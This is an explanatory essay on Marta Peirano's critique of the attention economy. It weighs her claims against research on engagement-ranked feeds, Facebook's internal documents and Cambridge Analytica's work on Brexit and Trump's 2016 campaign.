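# Marta Peirano on the attention economy, recommendation algorithms and political manipulation

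## Marta Peirano and the argument of "El enemigo conoce el sistema"

Marta Peirano (Madrid, 1975) is a Spanish journalist and essayist who writes about technology and political power. Her main work on the subject is *El enemigo conoce el sistema* ("The Enemy Knows the System"), published by Debate in 2019. In it she argues that a few internet companies built systems to hold people's attention and sell advertising, and that political campaigns and governments then used the same systems to manipulate voters. The book is part of a wider debate about the attention economy, the market in which companies compete for people's time and sell access to it, mostly to advertisers. That debate intensified after 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union, the United States elected Donald Trump, and journalists began to ask what part Facebook had played in both.

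Peirano came to the subject from free software and hacker circles. She founded the culture section of the online newspaper eldiario.es and later became its deputy editor. Ramos (2023), who interviewed her for the Peruvian newspaper *La República*, introduces her as a columnist for *El País*. She co-founded a CryptoParty in Berlin, part of a movement whose volunteers teach the public to encrypt their communications. Her 2015 handbook *El pequeño libro rojo del activista en la red* ("The Little Red Book of the Online Activist") explains encryption to newsrooms, whistleblowers and dissidents. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who exposed mass surveillance in 2013, wrote the preface.

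### The title and the seven chapters

The title of *El enemigo conoce el sistema* comes from Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon held that people who design ciphers should assume that the enemy knows the system. An opponent will eventually capture a machine or bribe a clerk, so the secrecy of a message must depend on the key, which its users can change, and never on the method. Peirano applies this maxim to the commercial internet, where, as she sees it, the companies that exploit the network understand it and the people who use it do not. Penguin Random House writes in its summary of the book that the enemy knows the system "but we do not". Rodrigo Petronio, who assessed the book for a guide that presents Spanish titles to publishers in Brazil, goes further and reads it as saying that the makers of the system will always be the enemy because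 they never share the keys with its users.

Martínez Rosella (2021), in a review for the philosophy journal *SCIO*, summarises the book's seven chapters: addiction, infrastructure, surveillance, algorithm, revolution, business model and manipulation. Peirano begins with addiction, and likens app design to the aroma engineering that made processed food so popular. In the infrastructure chapter, she treats architecture as a language of power and compares the centralised network with the radial street plans of imperial capitals such as Moscow. In the surveillance chapter, she uses the term "digital feudalism" for a bargain in which people hand over their location and habits in return for free maps, storage and email. The algorithm chapter is about software that learns from existing databases and reinforces the prejudices in them, which matters when courts, schools or lenders rely on it.

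The chapter on revolution is mostly history. It covers the free-culture movement and the file-sharers on one side, and Apple's Steve Jobs and the open-source promoter Tim O'Reilly on the other. Peirano counts both men as "toxic" visionaries. The chapter on the business model covers cookies, search advertising and data brokers, the firms that buy and sell personal records. The last chapter, on manipulation, runs from the propaganda of the Third Reich and the Iraq war to Trump and Brexit. According to Petronio, it also covers WhatsApp and secret groups, which Peirano regards as the next frontier.

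### From advertising to politics

The argument that connects these chapters starts with how the large platforms make money. Most are free to use and earn their revenue from advertising, and advertisers pay more to reach people they know something about. In an interview with Moreno (2019) for the Spanish magazine *La Marea*, Peirano said that social networks exist to extract data, and that addiction, often said to be their purpose, is only a tool for doing so, because people produce data while they look at the screen. Companies measure their success by engagement, the activity they can record on a platform, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent.

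She added that the most valuable companies in the world are all in this one business. That describes Google and Facebook well, but not Apple and Microsoft, which were also among the most valuable in 2019 and earned most of their money from devices and software.

The data then go into a recommendation algorithm, software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will do with it. The American activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for the feared result, in which personalised selection shows people mainly what confirms their views. Peirano's version, as Martínez Rosella reports it, is that the networks have helped to polarise campaigns by repeatedly whispering in each person's ear what that person wants to hear. She also holds that the algorithms encourage anger. These two claims can conflict, because a post from the opposing camp may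 hold an angry reader's attention for a long time without confirming anything the reader believes.

Companies that sell finely sorted audiences to shops can also sell them to political candidates. Microtargeting means sending different political messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them. The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that acquired the Facebook data of millions of people and worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. Peirano argues that such tools let political buyers show each group of voters a different reality, so that the groups have no common set of statements to argue about.

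Other operators reach voters through fake accounts and closed chats, without using the advertising market. They usually rely on disinformation, which is false or distorted content created and spread to deceive. In a passage that Petronio quotes, Peirano distinguishes this from propaganda. She says propagandists use the media in ethically doubtful ways to convince people of a message, while disinformers invent the message itself to frighten and confuse people, who end up embracing its dogmas to escape the fear. Her examples come from the years just before the book, when the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran fake American groups, and supporters of Jair Bolsonaro filled Brazilian WhatsApp groups with campaign material.

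Peirano's definition makes the success of the deception part of the word's meaning, a weakness that runs through her wider argument. Anyone who shows that a campaign spread disinformation therefore seems to have already shown that people believed it. But each step can happen without the next. A campaign can buy a targeted advertisement that hardly anyone sees. A million people can see one without changing their minds, and a voter who does change an opinion about immigration may still vote for the same party. Researchers can use court files and company documents to establish what a campaign did, and platform records to establish how many people it reached. To show that it changed beliefs or votes, they need experiments, or careful comparisons between people who saw the material and similar people who did not.

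### By-product or plan

Peirano's account suggests that political manipulation was an almost accidental by-product of advertising. She told Eliezer Budasoff in March 2026 on the podcast El hilo that the surveillance machine at first only accumulated data, that algorithms then used part of the data to sell advertisements, and that the same machinery later sold propaganda, political ideology and a view of the world fitted to each person. In her account, nobody needed to design a system for swaying elections, because a system for swaying shoppers already existed and was open to anyone who could pay.

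For the same reason, Peirano prefers Aldous Huxley to George Orwell as a guide to Western societies. The state in Orwell's *1984* rules through fear, violence and scarcity, while the rulers in Huxley's *Brave New World* keep people docile with pleasure. Peirano told Moreno that China is *1984* and the West is *Brave New World*. Western users can leave Facebook without being punished, but they stay because of what Peirano, quoted by Martínez Rosella, calls an "infinite capacity for distraction".

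Some of her other statements are hard to reconcile with the idea of an accident. In the interview with Moreno, she said that both kinds of society share the objective of iron control of the population, in her view to keep hold of the world's resources for as long as possible. She also called the industry's misleading vocabulary deliberate. People who hear of "the cloud" picture a kind of floating ether, when it is really an infrastructure for control and for recording data. Kalandraka, which published the Galician edition, *O inimigo coñece o sistema*, describes technologies that evolved "in a premeditated way" to keep eyes on the screen.

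Most of this is consistent if one separates the companies' purpose from its consequences. They set out to hold attention and gather data, and political manipulation could follow without anyone intending it at the start. The argument about advertising and elections does not depend on the claim about control of the population, which requires evidence of what the owners want. Peirano gave Moreno only conjecture on that point, saying she imagined that such people were already thinking of getting rid of the rabble and starting again from zero.

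### Reception and remedies

Reviewers in Spanish and Portuguese mostly praised the book. Moreno found it both chilling and necessary, and four years later La Marea (2023) still recommended it as one of the clearest and most instructive works on its subject. Martínez Rosella called it indispensable for people who work in communication, anthropology and philosophy. Petronio judged it excellent and well documented, and compared it to Shoshana Zuboff's work on "surveillance capitalism". He urged Brazilian publishers to translate it quickly because, he said, Brazil had almost nothing on the topic. He also mentions hostile online reviews that accuse Peirano of seeing manipulation everywhere, and answers that any critical study magnifies the bad side of its subject. That is a fair defence of the book's tone, but it doesn't show whether the manipulation worked.

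Neither Petronio nor Martínez Rosella checks the political claims against research on voters. Martínez Rosella also adds the false claim that Facebook owns Palantir, the American data-analysis company. The two companies share an investor, Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir and sat on Facebook's board for years. She also repeats without comment the book's claim that the human attention span fell from twelve seconds in 2000 to eight, supposedly less than a fish's. The figure spread through marketing reports, and journalists who tried to trace it found no study behind it.

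Peirano proposes collective remedies. She has little faith in the good-practice departments that Silicon Valley firms set up, and she did not tell Moreno's readers to delete their accounts. She said citizens should demand, whatever apps they use, that governments secure sovereignty over infrastructure and enforce data-protection law, above all against facial-recognition cameras. When Moreno asked what she would do first as European commissioner for industry, she said she would help European companies, or the cooperatives then appearing in rural areas, to lay fibre where there was none.

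These proposals address the problems in the chapters on infrastructure and surveillance better than those in the chapter on manipulation. People in a village with its own fibre network still see the same Facebook feed. Strict enforcement of data protection would help more, since microtargeting depends on personal data, but it would not stop a platform from ranking posts by the reactions they provoke, and it would do little about rumours that friends share on WhatsApp.

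### What Peirano has said since

According to Hay Festival's *Technological Sovereignty, Democracy and the Environment* (2022), Peirano wrote her next book, *Contra el futuro* ("Against the Future"), to help people face the climate crisis. She had already told Moreno that *El enemigo conoce el sistema* was a book about climate change, because she believed that governments and companies were building their surveillance in anticipation of mass migration and fights over water. Mexico's electoral institute published one of her lectures in 2022, which suggests that election officials had taken an interest in her work.

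Peirano gave her fullest recent statement in an El hilo interview in March 2026, and she withdrew nothing from her 2019 argument. She said the alliance between the technology industry and the state works exactly as it did when Snowden exposed it. But she thought the infrastructure had grown beyond people's pockets into their cities, and that artificial intelligence now allowed it to work as a system of total surveillance in real time. She thought this capacity changed everything, and said it "did not exist five years ago."

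But while Peirano worried mainly in 2019 that whoever holds the data can persuade people, by 2026 she was talking chiefly about the power to find them. Propaganda takes up a sentence or two of the interview. Most of it concerns war and deportation: Palantir's platform, the use of Anthropic's model Claude within it, the American operation that seized the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and software that shows immigration agents where to carry out raids.

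On generative AI, which produces text and images, Peirano worries less about forged videos than about trust. She argues that people believe chatbots because Google has trained users for twenty years to treat the first answer as the best one. She overstates her case when she tells Budasoff that everything on Google's first page of results is paid for. Google sells labelled advertisements on that page, but it doesn't sell places in the ordinary results. She also argues that the models repeat humanity's errors at scale, including racism and sexism, because they learn from its past. This is a reasonable explanation of their biases, but a poor measure of what current models can do.

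She rejects the label "Luddite" and says that AI excites her. She thinks it is too important to leave to seven American companies, and wants universities and governments to build it as a shared, decentralised project, as engineers once built the internet. She told Budasoff that the technical knowledge for this already exists, but she thinks a generation of politicians equal to the task is missing.

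## Feeds ranked for engagement and their effect on political views

Peirano begins *El enemigo conoce el sistema* with food. In the extract from the first chapter released by Penguin Random House, she says four companies make the smells and flavours of almost everything people buy, and food manufacturers mix fat, salt and sugar to find the "bliss point", the combination that gives the most pleasure. She credits the idea to Howard Moskowitz, who specialises in measuring sensation. She argues that humans evolved to cope with scarcity, so they keep eating when food is plentiful. Sugar releases dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system, and people who get too much of it become anxious without it and eat more.

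Peirano thinks app designers found a similar point for attention, and she explains how through the work of two psychologists. B. F. Skinner gave rats and pigeons a lever that released food. According to Deceptive Design's *Exploiting addiction*, the animals were more likely to keep pressing when the food came unpredictably than when it came on a fixed schedule. Someone who pulls down a feed to refresh it also gets unpredictable rewards, because most of the posts are dull but the next one may be good news from a friend.

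The other psychologist is B. J. Fogg, whose laboratory at Stanford trained many Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. At a workshop described in an article that Waldorf News (2017) reposted, Fogg explained that people act when they want to do something, are able to do it, and are prompted to do it, all at the same moment. The prompt, or trigger, works only if they are highly motivated or the task is very easy. A phone notification is a trigger, and opening the app takes one tap. Infinite scroll, which loads new posts before the reader reaches the end, makes carrying on easier than stopping. Fogg has become increasingly troubled that those who called these ideas dangerous may have been right.

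The comparison with junk food explains a habit but explains little about persuasion, since people can check their phones all day without changing a political opinion. Designers also create less of a feed's unpredictability than the comparison implies. The maker of a slot machine sets the odds, whereas a feed would be unpredictable anyway because friends post at odd times.

Peirano bases her claim that such habits have shrunk human attention on the untraceable eight-second figure. Critics of the industry disagree about whether people or goldfish have the longer attention span. A speaker in *9 segundos* gives millennials nine seconds, one more than a goldfish, while Peirano puts people below the fish. The psychologist Gloria Mark has measured something narrower, the time people spend on a screen before their attention moves. Santos (2025), in *Estar o no Estar*, gives Mark's averages as two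 and a half minutes in 2004 and about 47 seconds now. People may switch screens because their work requires it, so this large fall doesn't show that they have lost the ability to concentrate.

### How an angry post wins

The link between habit and politics is the order of the feed. When someone opens Facebook, the software gathers the posts that person could see and predicts, for each one, how likely the person is to like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

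score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a comment × weight of a comment) + … and so on for every action.

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. The real system has many more terms, and its designers change it constantly.

The weights became public through internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported the point system that Facebook adopted in 2018 to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* puts comments at 15 to 30 points, depending on length.

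Suppose a user could see two posts, a cousin's holiday photo and a stranger's attack on a political party. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are the ones used in 2018.

| Action | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Attack: chance | Attack: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
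| **Total** | | | **0.70** | | **1.55** |

The photo would draw 25 responses for every 100 views and the attack 15, but the attack would score more than twice as high because people argue under it. The formula gives furious and kind comments the same weight.

Facebook also applied multipliers that depended on whether the two people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. In this example, the photo would rank higher if the multiplier for strangers were below about 0.45 and the one for family stayed at 1.

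Much of the press coverage focused on the angry-face emoji. Facebook gave all reactions five times the value of a like because it took them as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to an article quoted by beSpacific. Managers dropped a proposal to reduce the weight that year but cut it to one and a half likes in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. That cut alone would hardly affect the example, since most of the attack's points come from comments. The photo would fall to 0.56 and the attack to 1.34.

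### What politicians did about it

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the 2018 change as a sacrifice and correctly predicted that people would spend less time on the site. But the documents show that Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in comments and shares that had run through 2017. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018 the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Facebook gave up some viewing time to get more activity, which complicates Peirano's picture of an industry that wants people to look at the screen for as long as possible.

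Facebook's researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They told the researchers that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

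This is some of the best evidence for Peirano's argument, although it appeared two years after her book. It shows professionals changing what they said to suit a ranking formula. But it is testimony from people with a reason to blame Facebook for their own tactics, and it has no comparison group. The same newspaper article cites a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics. That rise followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier under any algorithm.

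Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Another spokesperson told CNN that the new system wasn't a "sea change", because the old one already counted likes, comments and shares. Neither reply explains why Zuckerberg resisted a 2020 staff proposal to remove a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already removed it for civic and health content, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of falsehoods. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version, but would not launch it if it reduced engagement by much.

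### Facebook's experiments on its users

Peirano also cites Facebook's own research, but misreports one study. The book says that users regretted 71% of what they wrote and that the company keeps the deleted text. Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and found that 71% of the *users* typed something and didn't post it at least once. Users abandoned about a third of posts and 13% of comments. The researchers logged only that someone had entered text, and wrote that its content never went to Facebook's servers. They couldn't measure regret either, since a person may abandon a post after being interrupted.

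Peirano is right about the emotion experiment, but she leaves out how small the effect was. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that when feeds contained fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what people wrote fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. The anger about consent was justified, but the experiment is weak evidence that Facebook can control moods, because the effect was small and word counts are a crude measure of mood.

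On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with an "I voted" button and the faces of friends who had already clicked it. One smaller group saw the reminder without the faces, and another saw no reminder. Bond, Fariss, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, checked a sample of users against public voting records. Users who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw no reminder, and the reminder without faces made no difference. The researchers estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, most of them from friends of the people who saw it.

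Facebook can raise turnout slightly, which amounts to many voters when the audience is that large. Since the researchers assigned the message at random, the experiment gave neither party a deliberate advantage. A company that showed such a button only to one party's supporters could help that party without changing anyone's mind. The study shows how that could work, but provides no evidence that Facebook has done it.

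### Groups, searches and filter bubbles

Facebook's internal research supports Peirano's claim that flat-earth groups lead people to other conspiracy groups. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, quoted a 2016 internal presentation which found that 64% of all extremist group joins were due to recommendation tools. In 2019, a Facebook researcher set up an account for Carol Smith, an invented conservative mother in North Carolina. Zadrozny (2021) reported for NBC News that within two days Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers.

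These findings show that Facebook recommended such groups and that people joined them, but not how many would have found the groups anyway or already shared their beliefs. Carol Smith was a test account, so its experience can't show whether recommendations change anyone's views. Facebook announced in January 2021 that it would permanently stop recommending political groups, so Peirano's description fits the site of 2019 better than the current one.

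The evidence is much weaker for the book's claim that Google shows different people opposed pictures of Texas. Hannák, Sapieżyński, Kakhki and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, compared the results that real users and a control account received for the same searches. Personalisation changed 11.7% of results on average, and the main causes they could identify were the user's location and whether the user had logged in. Two people can come away from Google with opposed views of Texas, but often because they searched for different things, such as "gun rights" and "gun deaths".

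Facebook's filter bubble is real for some users but far from complete. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) found that about half of what the median American user saw in 2020 came from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and about 15% came from the other side. They then cut the like-minded share by roughly a third for some of the 23,000 people in their experiment. After three months, these people's opinions and feelings about the opposing party had not measurably changed.

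### Changing the feed to see whether opinions change

That experiment was part of a collaboration between Meta, Facebook's owner, and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen participants, out of about 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Over three months, those users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. In a companion study, the same team removed reshared posts from feeds. Participants saw less political news and knew less about current events, but again their opinions did not detectably change.

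Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024) raised a serious objection in a letter to *Science*. Around the election, Meta made emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of falsehoods. They estimated that these changes cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24%. The study they criticized had therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained algorithm. Its comparison is still valid for those months, but it can't show what Facebook's ordinary ranking does.

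Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, they asked 806 users in early 2023 to judge posts from the ranked feed and posts they would have seen in date order. Among political posts, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% showed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones. The study confirms, on another platform, the mechanism in the worked example. It doesn't show a lasting change in attitudes, because users gave their answers while looking at the posts.

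Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested attitudes directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down in some volunteers' feeds and up in others. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), ratings of the opposing party rose by about two points among those who saw less hostility and fell by about two points among those who saw more. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change nationwide. Nobody knows yet whether the shift would outlast the experiment.

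The strongest evidence that a feed algorithm can change political opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, the researchers assigned almost 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved to the right on several current issues. They became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and about seven points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, favourably. Their party allegiance and their feelings about the other party did not change. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move comparably to the left.

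YouTube is the platform most often accused of leading viewers down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of it and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations about subjects such as gun control. The recommendations changed which videos people chose but had little effect on their opinions. A single sitting is a weak test of a process that supposedly takes months, but the result is evidence against the idea that an hour of slanted recommendations can radicalise an ordinary viewer.

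### Why the results differ

The studies contradict each other less than the headlines about them did. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching it off, so their chronological feeds still showed those activists' posts. The 2020 experiments also mostly tested turning off an algorithm that had already shaped people's networks for years, so their null result would be expected even if the algorithm had influenced users earlier.

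The experiments also made different changes to the feed. A chronological feed has less incivility but more junk, and the two effects may cancel out, whereas Piccardi's extension moved only hostile posts. Piccardi's volunteers changed their feelings about the other party, while Gauthier's changed their views on issues but not those feelings. X in 2023, a year after Elon Musk bought it, also had a different algorithm and different prominent users from Facebook in 2020.

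All of these studies compare people who live in the same country and follow the same campaigns, so they cannot detect any effect that ranking has on political views by changing the campaigns themselves. If a party turns negative because the ranking favours attacks, as the Polish party said it did, people with a chronological feed hear the attacks too, and so do people who have never opened Facebook. An experiment on individual users would have this limitation however many users it included.

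None of these studies shows that a ranking algorithm decided an election, either. Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring votes. They paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump, but the result did not meet the statistical threshold the researchers had set in advance. They also tested the effect of the whole platform, including advertisements and friends, rather than its ranking alone.

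### Addictive design before regulators and courts

European regulators have acted mainly on the habits described in Peirano's first chapter. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires the largest companies to assess and reduce the risks of their services. In February 2026, the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok's design broke this law, partly because infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. That would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion the company reportedly hoped to take in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

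In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram, according to NL Times' *"Addictive design": Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules, says European Commission* (2026). It wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026). In November it addressed the ranking itself, telling TikTok to change a recommendation feed that risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok also rejected these findings, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

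In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Like the Commission's case, hers was about health and children, and the jury had no reason to consider how the apps affect voters.

In October 2025, weeks before a Dutch general election, the Amsterdam district court ruled on a complaint against Meta by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but they hid the option and returned users to the ranked feed when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to keep the user's choice in place. If the findings from X apply to Meta's apps, the order will help new users more than people who have spent years following accounts an algorithm suggested.

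## Cambridge Analytica and personalised advertising in the Brexit and Trump votes

A political campaign can pay to appear in people's feeds regardless of how the ranking formula would treat its posts, and it can choose who sees them. The industry Peirano describes, which tells each voter what that voter wants to hear, depends on this ability to choose. According to her Eurozine profile, *Marta Peirano*, she wrote about the Cambridge Analytica scandal in an article called "A blow to the democratic dream". Its introduction compares data-driven political marketing with electoral hacking because both target the weakest link, whether a susceptible person or a voting machine in a swing state. The comparison works only for the choice of target, since a hacker can change the count directly but a campaign still has to persuade the voter.

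Peirano also claims that each group of voters saw a different reality. This claim depends on dark ads, which are online advertisements visible only to the people the advertiser has chosen. In 2016 a campaign could run a Facebook ad without showing it on its own page, and could choose the audience by age, place, interests or a list of email addresses. Facebook had no public archive of political ads until 2018. Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital operation, told Bloomberg shortly before the election that "only the people we want to see it, see it".

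In July 2018, two years after the referendum, a parliamentary committee published the Facebook ads of Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign. Until then, most British voters did not know what the campaign had advertised there. Many of the ads were about immigration and suggested that Turkey was about to join the European Union. Others attacked bullfighting or complained that the EU stopped Britain from protecting polar bears. As Peirano says, someone worried about borders and someone fond of animals could therefore have seen quite different campaigns, and Vote Leave's opponents had little chance to answer either.

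### From a quiz to a voter file

Cambridge Analytica was an offshoot of SCL Group, a British company that sold influence campaigns to governments and political parties. It promised its American clients psychographic profiling, which means estimating personality traits from data such as Facebook likes to fit messages to them. In March 2018 its former research director, Christopher Wylie, told *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* that the company had taken the data of millions of users without their consent. The New Republic's *How Political Campaigns Are Messing With Your Mind* describes the aim as finding people's subconscious biases and writing messages to trigger their anxieties.

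The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University. In 2014 his company, Global Science Research, offered Americans a small sum to answer a personality questionnaire and connect their Facebook accounts to his app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, found that about half of them refused at first to share their Facebook data. The app then displayed a false assurance that it would not download their names or other identifying information. About 250,000 to 270,000 Americans answered the questionnaire and connected their accounts.

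At that time, Facebook also let apps collect data about a user's friends without the friends' consent. The quiz therefore collected data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate, or roughly 300 for every person who took it.

Kogan had personality scores only for the people who had answered the questionnaire. To estimate their friends' scores, he needed a model that found which pages extraverts liked more often than introverts did, did the same for each other trait, and applied those patterns to the friends' likes. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) had tested how well likes predict personal traits, using data from 58,000 volunteers, in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. Its personality predictions were less accurate. The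 correlation between predicted and measured openness to experience was 0.43, where 1 would be perfect, so likes accounted for about 18% of the differences between people in that trait. For most other traits the figure was lower.

SCL then matched the profiles to voter files, the lists of registered voters that American campaigns obtain from the states, and added consumer data from brokers. The last step was to write the ads, which Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, liked to illustrate with the example of gun rights. An anxious voter would see an ad with a burglar breaking in, and an agreeable, traditional voter would see one with a man and a child out shooting ducks.

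Errors accumulate along this chain. The model's predictions are wrong for some people, the matching links some profiles to the wrong voter, and the copywriter may be wrong about what persuades an anxious person. Kogan said after the scandal broke that his predictions were six times more likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong than to get all five right. By then he had good reason to play down his work, but the published correlations also suggest that the predictions were inaccurate.

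### What the regulator found about Brexit

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, opened its investigation in May 2017 after allegations about the "invisible processing" of personal data in the referendum, according to its *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update*. In a letter giving the ICO's final conclusions to a parliamentary committee in October 2020, Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham said that SCL and Cambridge Analytica had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries involving data from the UK Independence Party (ICO, 2020). BNN Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica wasn't involved in Brexit campaign, ICO says* reported that Kogan's data could not have helped the Leave side in any case, because it was about American voters.

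Denham's staff also examined the firm's methods and found that they were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". The firm probably exaggerated when it claimed to have 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans, and some of its employees doubted the predictions. The models were fairly accurate for people whose data was used to build them, but probably much less accurate for anyone else.

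Several news outlets took the letter as an acquittal. MediaPost's *Big Dada* said in its headline that Cambridge Analytica had broken no laws. But according to the law firm Wiggin, Denham also said that the ICO would have tried to act against the company's poor data practices if it had still been trading. The FTC had also ruled in December 2019 that Cambridge Analytica deceived the people whose data it took.

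Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope, and that informed inquirers had never alleged a link between the firm and the Leave campaigns. The first objection is fair, but the second is not, since Leave.EU, the unofficial campaign funded by the businessman Arron Banks, had announced in 2015 that it was working with Cambridge Analytica. A representative of the firm said in Eastwest's interview *Donald Trump's algorithm* that it had only spoken to the parties involved.

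Vote Leave bought its digital ads through AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that had also built software for SCL. The proven offences on the Leave side concern spending and consent. The Electoral Commission found that Vote Leave had exceeded its £7 million spending limit by almost £450,000, because it had coordinated with BeLeave, a youth group that spent £675,000 with AggregateIQ. The ICO fined Vote Leave for sending text messages without the recipients' consent. Vote Leave's ads are therefore a better case than Cambridge Analytica for examining whether targeted advertising helped Leave, but nobody has measured how many votes they changed.

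### What the firm did for Trump

Cambridge Analytica joined Trump's campaign in the summer of 2016, after working for his defeated Republican rival Ted Cruz, and received about $5.9 million. Its staff worked with Parscale's team in San Antonio, running polls and modelling which voters the campaign might persuade. In March 2017, a year before the scandal, the firm's executives admitted to *The New York Times* that they had never used psychographics for Trump. Their admission is stronger evidence than Kogan's because the company was still trying to profit from its reputation for the technique.

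The campaign relied much more on Facebook's own tools. According to an internal Facebook paper that Bloomberg obtained, Trump spent $44 million on the site between June and November 2016 and ran 5.9 million versions of his ads. Hillary Clinton spent $28 million and ran 66,000. Many versions differed only in a picture or a few words, and the software shifted money towards whichever did best. Andrew Bosworth, who had run Facebook's advertising business, wrote in a memo that leaked in 2020 that Trump won because he ran the best digital ad campaign Bosworth had ever seen. Bosworth also denied that the campaign had told different people different things. He had an interest in praising the product and in denying that customers had misused it, but his account contradicts Peirano's on an important point. He describes constant testing of a broadly similar message, with little need to model anyone's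 personality.

Other evidence fits her account better. In September 2020 Britain's Channel 4 News obtained the Trump campaign's 2016 database, which held records on almost 200 million Americans. An algorithm had sorted voters in 16 contested states into eight groups, including one labelled "Deterrence" that contained 3.5 million Black Americans. In Michigan, Black people made up 15% of voters but 33% of this group. Parscale had earlier said he was nearly certain the campaign ran no ads aimed at African Americans, and Trump's team dismissed the report as fake news. But before the vote, a senior campaign official had told Bloomberg about "three major voter suppression operations", one aimed at Black voters, and described plans to remind them that Clinton had once spoken of "super predators".

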